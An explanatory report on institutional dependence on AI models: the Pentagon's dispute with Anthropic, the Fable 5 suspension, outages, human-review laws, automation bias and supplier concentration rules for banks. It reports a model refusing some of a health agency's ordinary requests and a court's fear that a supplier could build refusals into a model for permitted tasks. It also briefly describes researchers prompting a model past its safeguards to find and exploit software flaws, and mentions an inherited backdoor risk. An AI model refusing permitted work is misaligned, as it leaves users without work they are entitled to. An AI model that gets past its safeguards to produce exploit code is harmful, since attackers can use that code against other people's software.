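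### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Two cases in 2026 show that a customer can quickly lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. One began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating to put Claude on its internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

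The Department held that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. The Department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

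On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* describes as a label normally reserved for American adversaries. The Department of War then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Civilian agencies regained access in early April.

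The Department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had shown no real basis for fearing sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the Department had installed it.

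On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

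The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the appeals ruling does not stop the rest of the government from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

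The appeals court was concerned that a supplier could build refusals into a model. Whichever side is right about the law, a buyer of any closed model would have trouble ruling that out, because it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model and would have to rely on the supplier's public statements. A mild version had already occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Judge Lin found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

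The contractors who had built Claude into products for the Department also had to plan for its removal, although they had no part in the dispute. The loss of the supplier is well documented, but harm to military work is an inference, mainly from the six-month phase-out. The phase-out suggests that the Department could not replace Claude immediately, though it may just have been an orderly handover.

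### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

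The government feared that users could get around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that Anthropic's work with the government to address the risks had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

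The government let selected American organizations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension.

For those nineteen days, software that sent requests directly to Fable 5 stopped working. The Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee) says that open sessions ended with an error and new ones ran on the customer's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. This was convenient for someone writing emails, but a bank that had validated Fable 5 for reading loan applications would have had no test results for the replacement.

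The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A careful customer would have had to test the model again, even though its name had not changed.

The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few hospitals or banks could have built anything important on it. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so customers could switch to them. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be far more serious. Foreign institutions have particular reason for concern, since the order targeted them and they had no vote in the country that issued it. In response to the suspension, a British minister raised the question of technological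 sovereignty.

An institution may not know that it depends on a particular language model. Anthropic has announced partnerships with Tata Consultancy Services and DXC, two large technology contractors that will build Claude into systems for banks, healthcare and other regulated industries. A bank that buys such a system deals with the contractor, and may not learn which model the system uses until that model stops responding.

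### An ordinary outage

A model can also become unavailable by accident. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the interface businesses use to access its models, failed or ran badly from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. California time. According to OpenAI, engineers had installed a monitoring program that sent too many requests to the software that controls the company's servers. The overload stopped parts of the system from finding one another and locked the engineers out of the controls they needed to remove the program.

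A chatbot outage of four hours and 22 minutes is a nuisance for most people, but its effect at a hospital depends on what staff can do in the meantime. Duke's staff run roughly 240 tasks a day on Scout, so an outage of that length would interrupt about 44 tasks if use were spread evenly around the clock, and more during working hours. Doctors could still read the charts directly, because Scout only searches records that exist elsewhere. If the model were the only way to access the records, the same outage could delay urgent treatment. OpenAI's account covers its own systems, so any harm to patients or bank customers that day has to be inferred.

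An outage would do more harm if staff had lost the skill to work without the model. A hospital whose outage plan relies on staff going back to the old way of working needs to check that they still can, for instance by having them work without the model on some days.

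## Rules that reserve decisions for people

Lawmakers have tried to limit decision dependence by reserving certain decisions for people. Some rules ban a use of AI. Others let a model recommend a decision as long as a person makes it, or let the model decide as long as a person can intervene. Nearly all of them rely on a reviewer noticing when the model is wrong, and experiments with doctors suggest that reviewers may not do this reliably.

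### Seven rules, from the strictest to the weakest

The table's ranking reflects legal force as well as wording. The nuclear pledge comes last because neither country could enforce it against the other.

| Rule | Wording that matters | Who must follow it | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act on AI therapy | AI may not "make independent therapeutic decisions" | Licensed therapists and anyone who offers therapy to the public | Handle scheduling, billing and notes, and draft treatment plans for a therapist to approve |
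| Kerala court policy | No findings, orders or judgments by AI "under any circumstances" | Judges and staff of the state's district courts | Translate and do administrative work, with approved tools and human checks |
| California SB 1120 | AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | Health insurers under state law | Summarise files, recommend denials and probably approve care |
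| California SB 947 | Employers "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | Private and public employers, from July 2027 | Supply the main reason for a dismissal, if a person corroborates it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Organizations that handle personal data under EU law | Decide alone if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person consents |
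| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Makers of high-risk systems | Recommend or decide, while a person can override it |
| US–China nuclear pledge | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The two governments, as a political commitment | Analyse warnings and intelligence, and help with planning |

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. But a therapist may use an AI-written treatment plan after reviewing and approving it, so the ban relies on human review for one important task. The act also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy,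 and this exemption may cover general chatbots that people use as therapists.

The High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy on AI use for the state's district courts in July 2025. Under the policy, judges remain fully responsible for what they sign, and courts must log every use of AI. A higher court can later use the log to find out whether a judge used a model, but not how far the model's summary of a case shaped the judge's opinion.

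California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers dismissals in every sector, including hospitals and banks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and, in a dispute, must prove that it followed the rules.

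The corroboration requirement is weak because a manager can meet it with the same data that produced the output, not only with personnel files or witness interviews. If a faulty log makes a nurse look slow at charting, a manager who checks that log will reach the same wrong conclusion. The penalty is only $500 per violation. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

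The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is older and more general. Under Article 22, a bank that relies on a contract or the applicant's consent to reject a loan automatically must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Under official guidance, adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to banks, which formally made the lending decisions.

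Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It will not apply before December 2027. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

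In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American law states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Both statements concern the final decision, so a model could still help judge whether missiles are on their way. A president with minutes to respond would have little chance to check that judgment.

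### One insurance denial

California's health insurance law, SB 1120, is a clear example of a rule that lets a model make recommendations but not refuse care. Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to approve an operation for a patient with severe back pain. The insurer's language model compares the request and the patient's records with the insurer's criteria. If they meet the criteria, software could probably approve the operation at once, because the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bars AI only from denying, delaying or modifying care. However, another sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians.

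In this case, the model finds no evidence of the six weeks of physiotherapy that the insurer requires and recommends a denial. The insurer now has to pass the request to a licensed clinician competent in the medical issues involved. The clinician must consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances.

A clinician's review of an insurance denial can become a formality if the clinician reads only a model's summary of the file. Suppose a patient is denied treatment for not having had physiotherapy. She did have it, at another clinic, but the proof is a scanned letter deep in her records. If the summary says she had none, the denial looks correct. The law requires the clinician to consider the patient's history but does not stop a model from selecting which parts of it the clinician sees. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues warn in *Toward Responsible AI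 in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) that such summaries may give reviewers "preconceived notions of the 'right' answer", and they call the general problem a "toothless human-in-the-loop".

Time pressure can have the same effect. The insurer must decide within five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. Those deadlines limit how long patients wait, but the law sets no minimum time for the review.

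A lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna concerns an extreme version of this. Cigna used PxDx, an algorithm that compares procedures with diagnoses and is not a language model. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used it to deny claims in batches without evaluating each one. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica had reported that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that one doctor allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month. That would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, while five minutes per claim would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 30 full-time doctors.

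Cigna calls ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue, but Courthouse News notes that this did not decide whether the claims are true.

If the clinician signs the denial, the insurer must send the patient a written explanation of the clinical reasons and give her surgeon the clinician's name and direct telephone number. This makes an identifiable person answerable for the decision, and the surgeon can call the clinician about the missing letter. But a model may also have drafted the reasons, in which case the explanation would show only what the model concluded.

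Patients can appeal denials. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public health insurance scheme for older people, in which insurers overturned nearly 82 per cent of denials on appeal. This rate can't be applied to all denials, because patients appeal only a small fraction of them, probably those with the strongest case. But it does suggest that the first review misses a good deal, whether or not AI was involved.

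SB 1120 also does not cover everyone in California. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules, and most American workers with employer insurance are in such a plan, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Federal law still requires a "full and fair" review of claims under these plans, but regulators have not explained what that means when an insurer uses AI.

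### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in 1999 among students who monitored a simulated cockpit. Students with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students with no aid.

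The habit of deferring to the model is partly reasonable. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every answer will spend most of her effort confirming correct answers. Colleagues may also expect her to justify disagreeing with the model, but seldom ask why she agreed. Language models probably make the habit worse, because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers.

Explanations are therefore an unreliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations from an image-reading system made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the system did not eliminate the effect. The paper also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations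 contained errors.

### What happens when professionals use a model

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI alone, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

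Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current language model. Later trials with doctors had somewhat better results. *AI Consilium* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the same group's 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) compared getting the model's opinion first with getting it second, and doctors did better either way than with conventional resources. Doctors with a model were not clearly better than the model alone in either the 2025 or the 2026 trial.

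An average score is a poor measure of whether a reviewer would catch a wrong denial. Testing this requires a trial that includes wrong advice, such as the one in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy* (2025) by Qazi and colleagues. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

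All of the doctors had taken a course on AI, including how to judge its output. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the course helped, but the course clearly did not remove the problem. This matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which says that people who oversee a system should be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The trial was small and used written cases, and a hospital would soon stop using a model that was wrong half the time. Rarer errors could be less harmful overall but harder to spot, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers has less reason to look closely.

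*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that reads tissue slides. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 0.2 per cent of all readings but 10 per cent of those in which the model was wrong. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, while an insurance reviewer with a model-written summary may have nothing to compare it with.

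Doctors can also err by rejecting good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted 67 cases in which doctors trusted a wrong answer from a reasoning model and 37 in which they distrusted a right one. They made fewer such errors with a system that used tools and let them follow its steps. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore probably prevent some mistakes and cause others.

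None of these trials involved insurance reviewers with a daily quota, and Mello and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI works in insurance is scarce. The trials do show that having a person review a decision is not enough to make it safe. How much a reviewer adds depends on what the reviewer can see and how often the model is wrong.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can make matters worse by legitimising bad systems. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. An agency that could not defend letting faulty software decide who receives a benefit may get approval for the same software by adding a reviewer.

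Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame. If the back patient's denial turns out to be wrong, her surgeon receives only the clinician's name. The vendor that sold the model and the manager who allowed two minutes per file are not named, though they may have had far more influence on the outcome.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most of the rules in the table rest on the assumption that review will work. Green does not conclude that software should decide alone.

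His objection is strongest against rules that a signature can satisfy, and weaker against the parts of the Illinois act that keep AI out of therapy altogether. It also doesn't show that patients would be better off if California repealed SB 1120. Insurers wrongly denied care long before they had language models, and without the law a patient could receive a denial that no clinician had looked at. Patients also gain something from having a person to telephone. But the objection does show that a regulator should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until somebody has tested the review.

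### When review can work

Supporters of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and argue that the rules should specify the conditions under which review works. Reviewers need enough time, information that does not come from the model, the authority to refuse, and an employer that measures how often they overrule the model and whether they are right to do so.

Time is the easiest of these to check, because an insurer's computers record when a reviewer opens a file and when she signs. A regulator could compare the number of denials with the hours worked and would quickly notice an average of 1.2 seconds per denial. A minimum time per file would be cruder, because some files need two minutes and others an hour, and a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

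It matters more that the person deciding has information independent of the AI system. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a professional assesses complex requests without a model's summary or recommendation. They accept that this will save less time. A less drastic option is for the clinician to record an opinion before seeing the model's recommendation. For dismissals, California could have required evidence from outside the automated system, so that the nurse's manager would have to look beyond the faulty log.

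Reviewers must be able to reject a model's recommendation in practice as well as on paper. Mello and colleagues report concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations to cut costs. If an insurer ranks its clinicians by speed or by how often they agree with the model, few will risk disagreeing with it over a borderline case. Reviewers also need the skill to reach a decision unaided, which may fade if they always work with a model.

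The override rate alone can mislead. The table gives an invented example in which 50 of 1,000 recommended denials are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong denials reversed | Right denials reversed | Override rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0 per cent | 50 |
| Careful | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 4.9 per cent | 39 |
| Distrustful | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 6.8 per cent | 58 |

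A rate of zero is a clear warning, because it means that the reviewer caught none of the 50 errors. But the distrustful reviewer overrules the model most often and leaves more mistakes than the one who signs everything. In general, if the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share h of its wrong recommendations and f of its right ones, review reduces the total number of mistakes only when

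e × h > (1 − e) × f.

A very accurate model makes few errors, so even a few needless reversals can outweigh the errors people catch. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to worsen the results of an AI that was better than they were.

However, some mistakes are worse than others. The careful and the distrustful reviewer each wrongly leave 20 patients without treatment, but the distrustful one also requires payment for 19 more treatments that the insurer's criteria would exclude. Many people would accept that cost, and SB 1120 reflects a similar preference by restricting AI denials much more tightly than approvals.

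To measure h and f, the insurer needs cases with known answers. It can mix some wrong recommendations into the reviewers' ordinary work and stop the resulting letters before they go out. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers sign 70 of 100 planted wrong denials, the insurer knows that their signatures offer little protection. SB 1120 requires insurers to periodically review the tool's performance, but not that of the people who are supposed to correct it.

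Some decisions cannot meet these conditions. No rule can give a president more time to assess a missile warning, and there may be no independent source to check the warning against. In such cases a government has good reason to keep the model out of the assessment that informs the decision, as well as reserving the final decision for a person.

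## Rules that limit dependence on a few AI suppliers

Financial regulators have the most developed rules on supplier dependence, because banks were already renting computing from a few cloud companies before language models became useful. The rules require each bank to identify the suppliers it depends on, and they put some of the suppliers that many banks share under direct supervision.

### From a list of suppliers to an exit plan

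As a first step in supplier oversight, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts and of the important subcontractors behind critical functions. Suppose a software contractor sells a bank a tool that summarises loan applications by sending each one to a language model on a cloud company's servers. Without the register, the bank might know only the contractor's name.

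The bank then decides which services are critical. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, counts a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal duties. A tool that saves a lending officer ten minutes by summarising an application is not critical if she can read the application herself. The tool may become critical once the bank has reorganised its lending around it, so the bank has to repeat the assessment from time to time.

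Regulators combine the registers to see how many firms depend on each supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. They can then designate a supplier as a *critical third party*, which places it under direct oversight.

The last two steps are a failure test and an exit plan. In the failure test, the bank runs an exercise in which it switches the tool off and checks whether it can still process loans. DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. It also requires a tested exit plan for services that support critical functions, so that the firm can leave a supplier without disrupting its business. For a language model, a useful exit plan would include the bank's instructions to the model and the cases used to validate it, because a replacement may respond differently to the same instructions.

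### The European and British regimes

DORA has applied since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets chose the first critical suppliers. They collected the registers, assessed each supplier with national supervisors, and let those they judged critical respond before publishing the list in November 2025. Each supplier on the list has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The overseer can examine the supplier's procedures for reporting incidents, managing subcontractors and keeping systems secure, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) explains.

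Britain moved more slowly. Its rules took effect in January 2025, but in April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Computer Weekly, *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). The first four designations of suppliers as critical third parties took effect on 13 July, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The Treasury designated five more in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

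| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Who supervises | One of those authorities, as lead overseer | The Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority together |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Nine: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
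| Main powers | Inspect suppliers and recommend changes | Gather information, and set and enforce resilience rules |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

European overseers can fine a supplier that withholds information, but they can't order it to follow a recommendation. The supplier may refuse and give its reasons. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. This threat is weakest against the suppliers that banks would find hardest to work without. British regulators can enforce their rules directly, but only for the particular services whose failure they think could affect the whole financial system.

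Designated suppliers still have outages. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud failure affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Both companies were already on the European and British lists. Two incidents are too few to tell whether the regimes shortened these failures or prevented others. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) says that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failure.

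### Why supervising the cloud is not enough

Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models and run clouds, but designating a cloud company does not necessarily bring its models under supervision. Britain, for instance, designated Google's cloud subsidiary but oversees only its systemic services.

If a bank rents an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, supervisors can ask Microsoft whether the service would survive the loss of a data centre. These regimes do not give them the power to ask OpenAI how much warning it will give before changing or withdrawing the model. Cloud oversight could not have kept Claude Fable 5 available in June 2026, when the American government's order, rather than a server failure, led Anthropic to suspend it.

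Regulators expect to add a model developer eventually. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet its criteria, though he gave no timetable. The British Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as use of AI grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

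There is a case for waiting, because the regimes are meant for suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and a bank using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't create that risk. But waiting is safe only if regulators can tell when banks start using language models for more important work.

### What regulators know about banks' use of AI

In October 2025, financial authorities could not see very well how much banks depended on a few AI suppliers. For the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), authorities from 19 jurisdictions and one international organization described how they monitored AI. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none more often. Many asked banks about AI from outside suppliers, but few tried to establish which uses were critical. The Board found little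 evidence that anyone had studied in depth how easily banks could replace an AI service.

The Board judged that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and making limited use of it in critical functions. In British surveys that it cited, outside suppliers implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44 per cent of those that firms named, up from 18 per cent. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses from outside suppliers as highly material, but a firm may not notice how much it relies on a tool until the tool fails.

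The Board also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that compared financial markets during ChatGPT outages and at other times. Outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. The association does not prove causation, but it suggests that some investors used ChatGPT enough for its absence to affect the market, which a bank's register of suppliers would not reveal.

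The Board proposes several indicators that would give regulators a better view:

- the share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers
- serious incidents at those suppliers
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group
- the number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI in critical operations
- the cost and performance of the alternatives
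- the number of institutions that use each popular model or source of training data

Knowing the sources of a model's training data would help regulators find shared failures, but banks can report those sources only if developers disclose them. A register of contracts may also omit open-weight models, because a bank can download one without signing a contract with its developer. When banks modify an outside model, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own.

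The Board's findings do not bind its members, so each country decides whether to collect any of this.

### A concentration index and what it hides

A common way to measure concentration is to square each supplier's market share and add the results. For n suppliers with shares s₁ to sₙ, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The index is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten suppliers of equal size. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

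Suppose four companies sell language models to a country's banks. A and B each have 30 per cent of the market, and C and D each have 20 per cent. A and B rent servers from the same cloud company, while C and D use two others. C built its model by fine-tuning B's open-weight model. The regulator's measure of concentration will depend on whether it counts sellers, cloud companies or the developers of the underlying models.

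| Counted by | Shares, per cent | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Largest share one fault could reach, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 30 |
| Cloud | 60, 20, 20 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 60 |
| Base model | 30, 50, 20 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 50 |

Combining two suppliers with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. A and B each hold 30 per cent of the market and share a cloud, so counting them as one supplier adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. A failure at that cloud would affect 60 per cent of the market, but a regulator that counted only companies would think the worst outage could affect 30 per cent.

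Counting suppliers by cloud provider would not reveal the risk of a backdoor in B's base model, which C's product might inherit even though it runs on different servers. A regulator therefore needs a separate index for each layer. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pretrained models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated at present. Nobody outside the developers could calculate a reliable index for training data.

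In the British survey, the top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud use, which alone adds at least 0.75² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.19 to the index. The top three model providers' 44 per cent share adds at least 0.44² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.06. The layers matter because a bank could have many models to choose from while most of them ran on the same few clouds.

Market share is also a poor measure of importance. A supplier that earned 5 per cent of banks' spending on AI would add 0.0025 to the index, even if it screened every bank's payments for sanctions violations. The Board's count of critical services per supplier would show that dependence.

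### What supervisors have started asking

American supervisors have so far questioned banks about their use of AI instead of writing new rules. According to unnamed sources in a June 2026 report by CNA, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They asked whether a bank could shut a system down and who had the authority to do so. They also asked about the suppliers' subcontractors, contingency plans and, according to one source, exit plans in case of a safety breach at a supplier.

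By October the questions had shifted to agents that act with little supervision. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked what limits banks set for agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether banks can trace each decision afterwards. They also asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology.

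The same report says European supervisors were more concerned with recovery. The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including better backups. One source said euro-zone banks also had to map their suppliers and make sure they could shut down and restart systems in a controlled way. The source added that some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a system entirely separate from the bank's main technology.

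These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the American agencies declined to comment in October. The questions are sensible, but being asked them does not oblige a bank to have good answers. American banks have little other guidance, because the revised guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

South Africa is considering a more formal approach. On 1 December its central bank and two financial regulators published a discussion paper, *Governance and regulatory considerations for AI in the South African financial sector*. Mawson (2026), in *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*, quotes one of the three as saying that AI is "already embedded in material functions across the financial system". Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector* that the regulators want to know whether firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers.

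The paper suggests creating a category of "systemically important AI service providers", according to Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, a summary of van Rooyen's article. The idea is based on the treatment of very large banks, which face stricter rules because their failure could bring down others. Such a category would focus on model developers, whereas European and British regulators began with cloud companies. It is only an idea so far, and the regulators will take comments until 26 February 2027.

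The South African regulators also note that most users of AI outside the largest banks depend entirely on outside suppliers for material functions. These smaller firms can't see how their models work, so they may need stricter governance than large banks, even though regulators usually ask less of small firms. In a 2024 survey of about 2,080 institutions, only 30 per cent of those using AI had board-level oversight of it. Many would therefore struggle to answer the American supervisors' questions.

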